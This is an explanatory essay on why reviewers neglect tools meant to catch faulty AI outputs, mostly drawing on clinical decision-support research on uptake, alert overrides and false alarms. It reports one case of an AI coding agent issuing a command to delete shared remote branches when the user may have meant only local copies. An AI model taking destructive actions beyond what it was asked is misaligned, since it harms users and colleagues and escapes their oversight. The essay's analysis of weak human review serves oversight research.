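# Why oversight tools for AI outputs go unused by the people meant to apply them

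## What an oversight tool is and what has to happen for it to work

An oversight tool is software that helps a person find, judge or stop an AI system's faulty outputs or actions. The reviewer is the person assigned to check the output, before or after it takes effect. The tools range from approval buttons in programming software to confidence scores on medical scans. Many do little good in practice because reviewers don't open them, dismiss their warnings, or look at them and still accept a wrong output.

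A typical case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps and runs commands on a computer as it goes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, stored on the programmer's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

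In Claude Code's manual mode, a command like this first appears in a permission prompt, where the agent asks the user to approve its next action. To refuse, the user has to read the command, notice that it points at the server, remember that they meant something narrower, and press the right key, probably while thinking about something else.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so even careful reviewers would approve nearly all of them, and we can't tell from the rate alone whether anyone was reading. But in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, which suggests that many were not. This matters because many agent systems depend on human review. A survey by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM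 Agents* (2026), found that 74% of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on people to evaluate the results.

Permission prompts appear for a whole class of actions, whether or not anything is wrong. Warnings appear only when software detects a likely problem; the best-studied are the hospital alerts doctors get about drug interactions. A critique is a second model's list of possible mistakes in the first model's output. Evidence and confidence displays show sources, highlighted passages or probabilities and leave the verdict to the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that marks suspect regions on a head scan and attaches a probability of bleeding.

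Review queues rank cases so that reviewers with limited time start with the ones most likely to contain faults. One system can combine a queue with other kinds of tool. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated such a system for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A statistical model ranks households by their risk of a payment error, a language model flags specific discrepancies in the file, and an experienced caseworker confirms or dismisses each flag.

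Some software needs little human review. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model blocks risky commands by itself, and the user gets no prompt for the commands it allows. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

### The chain from use to action

Five things have to happen before a tool helps someone stop a fault. The reviewer uses the tool; the tool flags the fault; the reviewer attends to the flag, judges correctly that the output is faulty, and acts in time. The probability of a catch is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

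P(catch) = P(use) × P(flag | use) × P(attention | flag) × P(correct judgement | attention) × P(timely action | correct judgement)

The vertical bar means "given". Every term refers only to faulty outputs, and every term after the first is conditional on all earlier steps succeeding. The table gives a worked example with invented numbers.

| | Use | Flag | Attention | Judgement | Action | Faults caught |
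|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 27% |
| Better detector | 60% | 99% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| More use | 95% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 43% |

At the starting point, nearly three faults in four get through, even though no single step looks terrible. Raising detection from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the detector's misses but adds about three percentage points to the share of faults stopped. Even a perfect detector would bring that share to only 30%. Raising use from 60% to 95% adds sixteen points. Multiplying any one term by 1.1 multiplies the whole product by 1.1, so the weakest term offers the largest gain because it has the most room to rise. Finding the weakest term in a given workplace requires measurement.

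The first term in the formula is the rate at which reviewers use the tool on faulty outputs, which can differ from the overall rate. Suppose a quarter of outputs look odd, and reviewers open the tool for 90% of those but for only 50% of the ones that look fine. Overall use is then 60%. If most of the faults are in outputs that look fine, the first term is closer to 50%.

Measuring each step separately and multiplying the averages is also risky. Chohlas-Wood's simulation gives each detectable payment error an 80% chance of being flagged, and each real error that a caseworker reviews an 80% chance of being corrected, so at most 64% of detectable errors get fixed. That is reasonable for a simulation, but in real files the errors that software finds easily may also be the ones that people confirm easily. The correction rate would then be higher among flagged errors than among errors in general.

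The steps also affect one another. An employer who makes the tool compulsory might raise use from 60% to 95% but cause people to click through it without paying attention. If attention fell from 70% to about 44%, the gain would disappear.

The formula leaves out the faults that reviewers catch without any tool and the harm done when they sometimes reject correct outputs.

### What can go wrong at each step

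Uptake is the number of times people use a tool divided by the number of times they could have used it. For decision support in medicine, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reported uptake of about a third. Even a permission prompt, which interrupts the work, can fall short of full uptake because users can switch it off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

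Whether the tool flags a fault depends partly on the information available to it. In the SNAP simulation, the tool cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file indicates that the job exists. Flags can also be wrong. A tool's positive predictive value is the share of its flags that point to a real problem. Chohlas-Wood assumes 80%. In practice, this figure depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all outputs or actions that are faulty, because a tool that screens mostly sound work will raise most of its flags on sound work.

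A reviewer overrides a warning by dismissing it and going ahead. An override is appropriate only if the warning did not matter in that case. Turning down the AI output itself is called rejecting it. Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to warnings after exposure to many of them. Studies define the term inconsistently, and some count any high override rate as fatigue, even when most of the overrides were appropriate.

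A reviewer who pays attention can still judge wrongly. Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation without enough checking, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Reviewers may not realize how far they fall short of this. In the experiments of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who oversaw an agent's work often expressed high confidence just after missing a silent defect, and seeing the outcome of one round did not correct their confidence in the next. One remedy designers have tried is cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think for themselves, for instance by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's.

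The last step is to act before the output takes effect, because a correct review can't stop a command that has already run. US medical regulation includes a version of this step. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices. One criterion, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the agency's position that software may not leave time for this review when a decision is time-critical.

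Gaube and colleagues name five preconditions for oversight: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, the overseer is able to act, and an intervention is feasible. These correspond fairly closely to the last four steps of the chain. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity and want organisations to assign people to it and train them, so they hardly consider whether anyone opens the tool as a separate question. That question does arise for ordinary users of an agent, who are trying to get their own work done and have to supervise the agent at the same time, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

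*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts an account from Sterz and colleagues that describes the overseer rather than the chain of steps. In this account, an effective overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. A failure of motivation could occur at almost any step of the chain.

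Overall results rarely show which step failed. The 13.6% in the approval experiment could come from people who never read the command or from people who read it and thought it was fine, and the two groups would need different help. Seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real work, at least measure how often reviewers catch faults overall. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) pairs them with narrower indicators, such as the median review time compared with the time available. It also proposes a blunt test: no review is taking place if the operator never overrides a machine that has a measured error rate above zero.

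### Clinical decision support and implementation science

Medicine has the longest record of people using, ignoring and misusing tools of this sort. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace it to the 1970s, when the programs were slow, poorly connected to other systems and largely confined to universities. Most later systems work from explicit if-then rules. The software compares a patient's details with stored medical knowledge and shows the result to the clinician, who decides what to do. Drug-safety alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions, are among the most common forms.

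Such systems can succeed in trials and then fail in ordinary hospitals. Implementation science studies why methods that work in trials are or are not used in routine practice. *Welcome to Implementation Science* (Eccles and Mittman, 2006), which launched the field's journal, centred its definition of the field on "systematic uptake". Even methods that have been adopted can go almost unused. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites an audit which found that 75% of hospitals in Norway had adopted remote consultations in principle, yet fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties took place that way in 2013.

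Researchers in the field use frameworks, which are organised lists of the things that help or hinder. The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research dates from 2009. In its present form, which Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, set out, it has 48 constructs and 19 subconstructs in five domains:

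- the innovation itself, including its evidence, cost and complexity;
- the outer setting, such as laws, funding and market pressure;
- the inner setting, meaning the organisation, its culture and how well the innovation fits its workflows;
- the individuals, with their needs, capability, opportunity and motivation;
- the implementation process, from planning to later adaptation.

The tool is demanding to use. In the survey behind the update, 58% of the researchers who responded thought the earlier version was at least partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% called it easy for non-researchers to use.

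Greenhalgh and colleagues built the NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) framework from a literature review and six case studies. It covers the medical condition, the technology, its value and for whom, the people who have to adopt it, the organisation, the wider system, and how all of these adapt over time. Users rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex. In the case studies, complicated programmes were difficult but possible to introduce, while those with complexity in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". The framework's developers intend it to guide conversations and warn against treating it as a checklist.

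*Identifying barriers and facilitators to successful implementation of computerized clinical decision support* (Abell, Naicker and colleagues, 2023) applied NASSS to 44 studies of hospital systems. Fit with workflow came up most often, in 19 of them, but that count does not measure how much it matters. Both frameworks are most useful for the first step of the chain, where they suggest why people do not use a tool. They are much less useful for working out whether a reviewer who does use it will reach the right verdict.

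### How far the comparison with medicine holds

In medicine, the software usually checks a person's work. An alert appears only after the doctor has seen the patient, chosen a drug and entered the order, so a doctor who overrides it without reading is still acting on their own decision. In AI review, a person checks the software's work, sometimes with the help of more software. If that person approves the work without reading it, the machine's decision stands, and it's possible that no one has thought about it.

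The evidence on uptake and on warnings still applies fairly well despite this reversal. Whether people open a tool in the middle of a busy day, and how they respond after a long run of irrelevant alerts, depends mostly on attention and working conditions, regardless of who produced the work. The mechanisms carry over better than the exact rates, so the use of tools at a third of opportunities in hospitals doesn't predict how often people will use a programming tool.

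Evidence on whether the person or the tool is more likely to be right carries over much less. A doctor who overrides a drug alert often knows something about the patient that the rule did not use. Sutton and colleagues recommend that interaction alerts draw on laboratory values, other medication and administration times to make them more specific. A reviewer of AI-written code may have less information about the code than was used to produce it, and the error rate changes with each new model. Past studies of how often clinicians were right to override alerts are therefore almost no guide to how often a reviewer would be right to reject an AI output.

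Agents widen the difference. Mitchell and colleagues note that older systems gave the overseer a single prediction or risk score to check, whereas an agent produces a long stream of intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Even short outputs are hard to review when there are many of them. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

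The industry matters less than whether software is checking a person's work or a person is checking the software's. The SNAP proposal isn't about medicine, but its software looks for mistakes in caseworkers' decisions, much as a drug alert looks for mistakes in a doctor's. A radiologist who has to confirm or correct a program's reading of a scan is in the same position as the programmer at the permission prompt, so studies of radiologists doing this bear directly on AI review.

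## Why tools that are available are not taken up

Hospitals usually let clinicians choose whether to use decision support, and most of the time clinicians don't. Kouri and colleagues looked for controlled studies from 2000 to August 2020 in which use was voluntary. Clinicians either had to open the tool themselves or could ignore it when it opened automatically. Across the 55 studies that reported uptake, which covered 3,607 clinicians and 373,608 patients, pooled uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

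That figure mixes three ways of counting. Uptake averaged 26.1% in studies that counted events, such as alerts that clinicians responded to, 32.9% in those that counted the patients or visits for which clinicians used the tool, and 65.6% in those that counted clinicians who used it at least once. A doctor who uses a tool only in the week it arrives counts as a user under the third method but adds little to the other two rates. Only four studies reported more than one of these rates, so differences between the tools may explain part of the gap. For the first step of the chain, the rate per event or per patient is the one that matters.

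Most researchers don't report uptake. Of 443 studies that otherwise qualified for the review, 12.4% reported it. A guideline for trials of digital health tools has recommended reporting it since 2011, with no visible effect. Up to that year, 11.9% of the eligible studies reported uptake, compared with 13.2% afterwards. Kouri and colleagues suspect that true uptake is lower than 34%, because researchers who find low uptake have less reason to publish it. When a trial finds no benefit and doesn't report uptake, readers can't tell whether the tool was ineffective or unused.

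Low uptake could explain much of the disappointment with decision support. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials and found that the tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from 39.4% in the typical control group to about 45%. In the 30 trials that reported yes-or-no clinical endpoints, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target, the median gain was 0.3 points.

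If clinicians used these tools at about a third of opportunities, and the tools had no effect when unused, the gain per use would be about 17 points (5.8 divided by 0.342). This estimate is rough because it uses the uptake rate from a different set of trials and assumes that clinicians opened the tools for typical patients. Kouri and colleagues also note that a tool people seldom open may still remind them of the guideline behind it, and that nobody has measured how closely uptake and outcomes rise together.

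### What predicts use and what predicts effect

Kouri and colleagues also asked why some tools were used more than others. They recorded whether each tool had each of 52 features, covering its clinical context, the content of its advice, the software and how the hospital introduced it. They then ran a meta-regression, which tests whether studies of tools with a given feature report higher uptake than studies of tools without it.

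Two features predicted uptake. One was a formal check before launch, such as a chart review, that the patient data the tool needed were available and sound. The other was that the project team had identified other obstacles to the behaviour they wanted and tried to remove them. For example, a doctor has little reason to open a tool that recommends a drug their patients can't afford.

The associations are large but imprecise. For a tool with 34% uptake, the data check would correspond to an increase to about 63% (confidence interval roughly 40% to 82%), and the removal of other obstacles to an increase to about 73% (39% to 92%). Only seven of the 58 tool versions in the model had other obstacles removed.

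No feature of the content or the software predicted uptake. The candidate features included whether the tool explained its reasoning, whether users found the advice clear, and whether the tool had passed a usability test. The analysis is too weak to show that design doesn't matter. With 52 candidate features and 58 tool versions, it will miss some real associations and find some accidental ones. Kouri and colleagues call the model exploratory. It accounted for 38.6% of the variation in uptake between studies, and the remaining differences were still far larger than chance would produce.

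The descriptions of the tools were also unreliable. When the original researchers checked the coding of their own studies, they changed an average of 8.7 of the 52 entries, or about one in six. Researchers from 25 of the 55 studies never replied, so the entries for those studies probably contain errors at a similar rate. Such errors would tend to make any real effect of design harder to detect. Some features also hardly varied. For example, advice reached the clinician at the moment of need in 52 of the 55 studies, leaving only three for comparison. The safest conclusion is that good design has often failed to produce high uptake by itself.

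Other reviewers have reached different answers about which features predict an effect on care. In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 randomised trials. They called a tool effective if it improved the trial's main measure of care or of patients' health by a statistically significant amount, and 58% of the tools qualified. Tools that required clinicians to give a reason for overriding the advice had 11 times the odds of success (confidence interval 2 to 64). Tools that also advised the patient did better, as did tools whose own developers ran the trial. Tools that displayed their advice inside the electronic record or ordering system had 0.37 times the odds of success.

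Uptake is only the first of the steps on which a tool's effect depends. Requiring a reason for dismissing a warning makes it more laborious to dismiss, so this feature works mainly on people who already have the warning in front of them and can't help with a tool that nobody opens. Kouri and colleagues tested the feature against uptake and found a positive but very uncertain association. Kwan and colleagues found that tools with a compulsory reason improved care by 4.8 points more than tools without one, but the interval began at 0.1 and their final model did not retain the feature. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, cite two further reviews that link success to asking clinicians for agreement or a reason. The direction is fairly consistent across this evidence, but the size of the effect is unknown.

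A more effective warning can also do more harm. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. To override the alert, the prescriber had to certify that the patient had a specific kind of pneumonia or else contact the pharmacist. Prescribers who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% in the control group, where pharmacists telephoned prescribers instead. The investigators stopped the trial because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed.

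### The AI stethoscope

TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practice, is the clearest recent case of low uptake in medical AI. A doctor holds the stethoscope, which contains electrodes and a microphone, to the patient's chest for 15 seconds. Algorithms then return a yes or no for each of three conditions: a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device with training and 109 to carry on as usual (*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, 2026).

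The main analysis was by intention to treat, so it compared all the patients registered at the two groups of practices, about 1.55 million people, whether or not a doctor had ever used the AI-enabled stethoscope on them. New diagnoses of heart failure were 0.94 times as frequent in the practices with the stethoscope (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that detection of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

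The stethoscope was used too rarely to have much chance of making a difference. Over twelve months, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with it, which is about one each per month and fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. A comparison discussed below suggests that it more than doubled detection among the patients it was used on. Even if it did, diagnoses across the practices would have risen by 22%, the increase that the trial's designers considered clinically meaningful, only if those patients had accounted for about a sixth of the heart failure that doctors would have found without it.

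Use also fell over the year. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after twelve months. Galvin's *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* (2025) gives the same percentage for practices that had stopped using it regularly, so some of them may still have been using it occasionally.

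Average use does not show this. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) planned to intervene if use at the six-month review averaged fewer than five recordings per practice per month. Over the year, it averaged about eleven. A minority of keen practices can keep the average well above such a threshold while most of the others give up, so anyone monitoring uptake should count the sites that have stopped.

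Kelshiker, quoted by Medcalf in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, says clinicians stopped using the stethoscopes because of extra steps and poor integration with electronic health records. Under the trial's protocol, clinicians had to install an app on their own phones, log in, pair the phone with the stethoscope and have a working data connection. They had one training session. After the six-month review, the trial's steering committee could consider remedies including integration with the health record, repeat training and interviews. The trial also set no expectation of use, which, according to the protocol, might limit sustained use.

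The press coverage paid more attention to a second comparison. Patients whom doctors had examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the control practices, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why these figures are shaky evidence that the device works and that the doctors were the problem. The trial randomised practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their health records, so the comparison leaves out the rest.

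A doctor is more likely to use a heart monitor on a patient who is breathless and has swollen ankles, but would also be more likely to order a blood test for that patient without any AI. A reader's comment on Lumley's post quotes the trial paper as saying that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. The control patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, which could have been about a sore knee. Statistical matching can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but it can't easily adjust for whatever made the doctor suspicious, because that may not be in the record.

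The intention-to-treat result is another reason to doubt the larger numbers. Suppose the examined patients, being older and sicker, would have accounted for 8% of heart failure diagnoses even without the stethoscope. A 2.33-fold increase among them would have raised the practices' total by about 11%, far above the 2% at the top of the trial's interval. The confidence interval for the 2.33 runs from 1.28 to 4.26, and an increase at the bottom of that range would have added only about 2%. So the stethoscope may well help the patients doctors examine with it, but probably by less than the headlines suggested.

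Some evidence from outside the trial suggests that this kind of device can detect disease. Hinze describes a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over in which an AI stethoscope picked up 12 of the 13 cases of significant valve disease (92.3%), while an ordinary stethoscope picked up six (46.2%). That is a small number of cases, and several of the researchers were current or former employees of the manufacturer. The study also did not test whether GPs would use the device, because trained study coordinators operated it as part of their job.

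### The recurring barriers

Abell and colleagues collected 227 barriers and 130 helpful factors from 44 hospital studies. The most common theme was fit with workflow, followed by the usefulness of the output (17 studies), technical design (16), trust in the data and evidence behind the advice (15), and fit with the user's role or setting (14). Most themes helped uptake in some hospitals and hindered it in others. These counts come largely from interviews and surveys, so they reflect what clinicians say about their own behaviour and what researchers thought to ask.

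Extra steps are the best-documented barrier. The review *Bridging the Gap* includes a study in which Petitgand and colleagues tried out an AI system in a Canadian emergency department. Patients answered questions on a tablet, and the software extracted their main complaint, their history and any signs of a serious condition. It could not send the results to the department's other systems, so staff had to print them and hand them to the physician, which they did not always do. In those cases, the effect on the patient was the same as if the physician had rejected the results.

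An oversight tool adds time to every case but helps only in the few where it changes the decision. Thirty seconds is little time to spend catching a serious error, but a clinician who uses the tool 40 times a day spends 20 minutes on it, which is a lot if it changes only two decisions a month. Programmers who switch off an agent's permission prompts may be making much the same calculation.

Kouri and colleagues' regression provides some statistical support for a second barrier, which is missing or unreliable data. If the record lacks a value, the clinician has to type it in, which adds another step. If the value is out of date, the advice may be wrong, and a clinician who has caught the tool using an old weight or an abandoned prescription has a good reason not to open it next time.

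Advice that arrives after a decision is too late to help, but well-timed advice can also go unused. Arts, Medlock and colleagues (2018, *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system*) built a tool for Dutch general practitioners that responded in real time and was meant to be unobtrusive, because earlier systems had failed in these respects. Doctors still hardly used it. The evidence is also mixed on whether software should offer its advice automatically. Van de Velde and colleagues list two earlier analyses in which automatic advice predicted success and two, including that of Roshanov and colleagues, in which it did not.

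Clinicians ask for tools that are part of the electronic record, and the lack of this integration hampered the stethoscope trial. Yet Roshanov and colleagues found that advice inside the record was less likely to improve care. They suggest that a prompt has less effect when it appears among many others. If so, putting a tool in the record could increase its use but also make its advice easier to ignore. Their trials date from before 2010, and record systems have changed a lot since then, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

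Clinicians also doubt that the tools help, and they are sometimes right. Galvin reports that about two thirds of the patients whom the AI stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. In the Canadian pilot, physicians said the system worked well for simple complaints, such as a broken leg, but badly for patients who had several problems at once. They needed help mainly with the more complicated patients, since few emergency physicians need help recognizing simple injuries.

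Low uptake isn't always a failure. A clinician who consults a tool only when unsure may be using it sensibly, and a hospital that pushed uptake to 100% could waste a lot of time. But consulting the tool only when unsure does nothing about errors in cases that look routine.

There is less evidence that threats to professional autonomy deter use than their regular place on lists of barriers suggests. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 papers on hospital systems and sorted the findings into 70 "time-points", each a measurement at a known interval after launch. It grouped autonomy with trust and other beliefs about the tool, and this whole group was a barrier at only four time-points. Usefulness and related advantages over the old way of working were a barrier at 17 and a help at 36. In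 some of the studies, nurses viewed the systems more favourably than doctors did, and junior doctors more favourably than senior ones. Senior doctors may resent the interference, but they may also learn less from the advice.

Researchers have written even less about what happens when no one is responsible for using a tool. In Newton and colleagues' review, unclear roles and poor access to information together appeared as a barrier at two time-points. The problem may be rare, or clinicians may seldom mention it in surveys, because a person who doesn't regard a check as their job is unlikely to list its absence as an obstacle.

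In TRICORDER, each clinician decided whether to use the stethoscope, and nobody had to explain why they hadn't. The protocol provided for an email every six months to one nominated clinician per practice, with the number of positive results and the share of those patients who went on to a specialist or to treatment. The listed contents did not include how often the practice had used the device, so a practice that had stopped using it would have received a report with very little in it.

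### How the barriers change after launch

Most studies of uptake examine a tool at a single point in time, often soon after its introduction. Newton and colleagues arranged their material by time since launch, which ranged from the first days to 18 years. The table shows some findings typical of each period.

| Time since launch | Time-points | What clinicians reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | 33 | Little insight into how the tool works, missing instructions, slower work |
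| 7–12 months | 12 | Better skills, but doubts about input data, delays in care and new kinds of error |
| 1–2 years | 10 | Continuing poor fit with workflow |
| 2–5 years | 5 | Weighing advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two disagreed |
| Over 5 years | 10 | Workarounds for the tool's limitations, requests for further changes |

Some early problems fade as people learn the system, but others become visible only with experience. People need months of use to notice that a tool is drawing on bad data, so their satisfaction in the first few weeks is a poor guide to whether they will still trust it a year later. The most persistent complaints, which came up in every period, were about usefulness, design and fit with existing work. Newton and colleagues conclude that such problems may last if nobody deals with them early.

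A tool can also deteriorate even if nobody changes it. In two of the hospital cases, changes to a related information system disrupted how clinicians used their decision support, in one case more than five years after launch. Tools therefore need continued monitoring, but there is little sign that they usually get it. Newton and colleagues found no mention of user feedback, monitoring or other parts of the implementation process in studies conducted more than two years after launch.

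The sequence is less certain than it looks in the table. The periods come from different studies of different tools, and hardly any researchers followed one tool over time. Nearly half of the time-points fall in the first six months, and only five lie between two and five years. Newton and colleagues also excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers because they did not state when the data were collected. Survivorship bias probably distorts the later periods as well, because tools still running after five years are the ones hospitals decided to keep. Long-term users appear to use good sense in combining the advice with their own judgement, but this may partly be because those who found the tool useless had stopped using it.

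Staff turnover also makes uptake harder. Staff tend to be trained when a tool is launched, and the later studies hardly mention training. Newton and colleagues found no study of how new staff took up a tool already in place, although in a hospital with rotating doctors, new staff may soon be most of its users.

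## How false alarms lead reviewers to override warnings

Automatic warnings reach people who would not open a separate tool. For example, when a doctor enters a prescription, a box may warn of a drug interaction and require a response before the doctor can continue. Most of the time, the doctor closes the box and goes ahead. People usually blame these overrides on the number of warnings, but accuracy matters too. When faults are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms, and the people who receive the warnings notice that most are false.

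### Why most warnings are false

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone. Neither tells reviewers how likely a particular warning is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

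The numerator is the share of all outputs that are both faulty and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector flags 90 of the faulty outputs and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 sound ones. The reviewer receives 585 warnings, and only about 15% of them are real. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

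| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | True warnings | False warnings | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Perfect sensitivity | 1% | 100% | 95% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Better specificity | 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Fewer faults | 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Perfect sensitivity barely increases the share of warnings that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV), because false alarms come from the sound outputs, which outnumber the faulty ones by 99 to 1. Raising specificity by four points triples the PPV.

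The last row shows a problem for anyone overseeing an AI system that keeps improving. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, the same detector raises about as many false alarms as before but only a tenth as many true ones. Reviewers will think the detector has become worse, although it hasn't changed. To bring the PPV back to 15%, the developers would have to raise its specificity to about 99.5%.

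*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) reviewed the medical records behind 382 medication alerts from a system that raised about one alert for every ten orders. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher, because the researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the sampled alerts. Since at most 28 of those were relevant, doctors must have gone along with at least 154 that weren't.

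### When it makes sense to dismiss a warning

Suppose that checking a warning takes ten minutes and always settles the question. At a PPV of 15%, a reviewer spends just over an hour on checks, on average, for each fault found. Dismissing the warnings saves time if a missed fault would take half an hour to fix later, but the checks are worth making if it would take a week to fix or would injure a patient. At a PPV of 2%, each fault found takes more than eight hours of checking, which only serious faults justify.

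A reviewer can have good reasons to dismiss most warnings, but this becomes a problem when dismissal is a habit and the reviewer stops considering which warnings are worth ten minutes. In the first example, someone who dismisses all 585 warnings is right 495 times, or 85% of the time, but stops none of the 90 faults that the detector found. Someone who checks one warning in ten at random will find about nine of the faults. To do better, the reviewer needs to see from the warning itself whether it deserves attention, which is hard if trivial and dangerous interactions appear in the same box.

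Experience only slowly corrects the habit of dismissing warnings, if it does at all. Most dismissals do no harm, because most of the warnings were false. Even when a doctor dismisses a true warning, the patient may come to no harm, or may fall ill weeks later and see someone else.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scored hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of the stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays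 involved sepsis, and the rest were false alarms.

Rarity was not the main reason for this, since sepsis was fairly common among these patients. At the same prevalence, the detector in the worked example would have had a PPV of more than 50%. Epic's model had a specificity of 83%, so it raised a false alarm for about one in six patients without sepsis.

Even the 12% overstates how useful the alerts would have been, because doctors may already know that a patient has sepsis when a correct alert appears. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

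These 2021 results come from an older version of Epic's sepsis model, so they don't show how accurate the current one is. In 2022, Epic released a second version with a changed definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Prevalence still differs between hospitals, so each hospital has to measure its own PPV at the threshold it uses.

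### What an override rate can't show

Researchers have far more data on how often clinicians override warnings than on whether they were right to. The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8% (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Overriding an irrelevant alert does no harm, but the proportion of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies.

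In a study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 82,889 (53%) of 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders, according to HealthExec's *Providers override half of CDS alerts*. About half of those overrides were appropriate, so the total alone doesn't show how often clinicians were wrong to override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, breaks down override rates and appropriateness by type of alert. The last column of the table multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

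| Type of alert | Overridden | Appropriate, among overrides | Overridden inappropriately, among all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Substitute from the approved drug list | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

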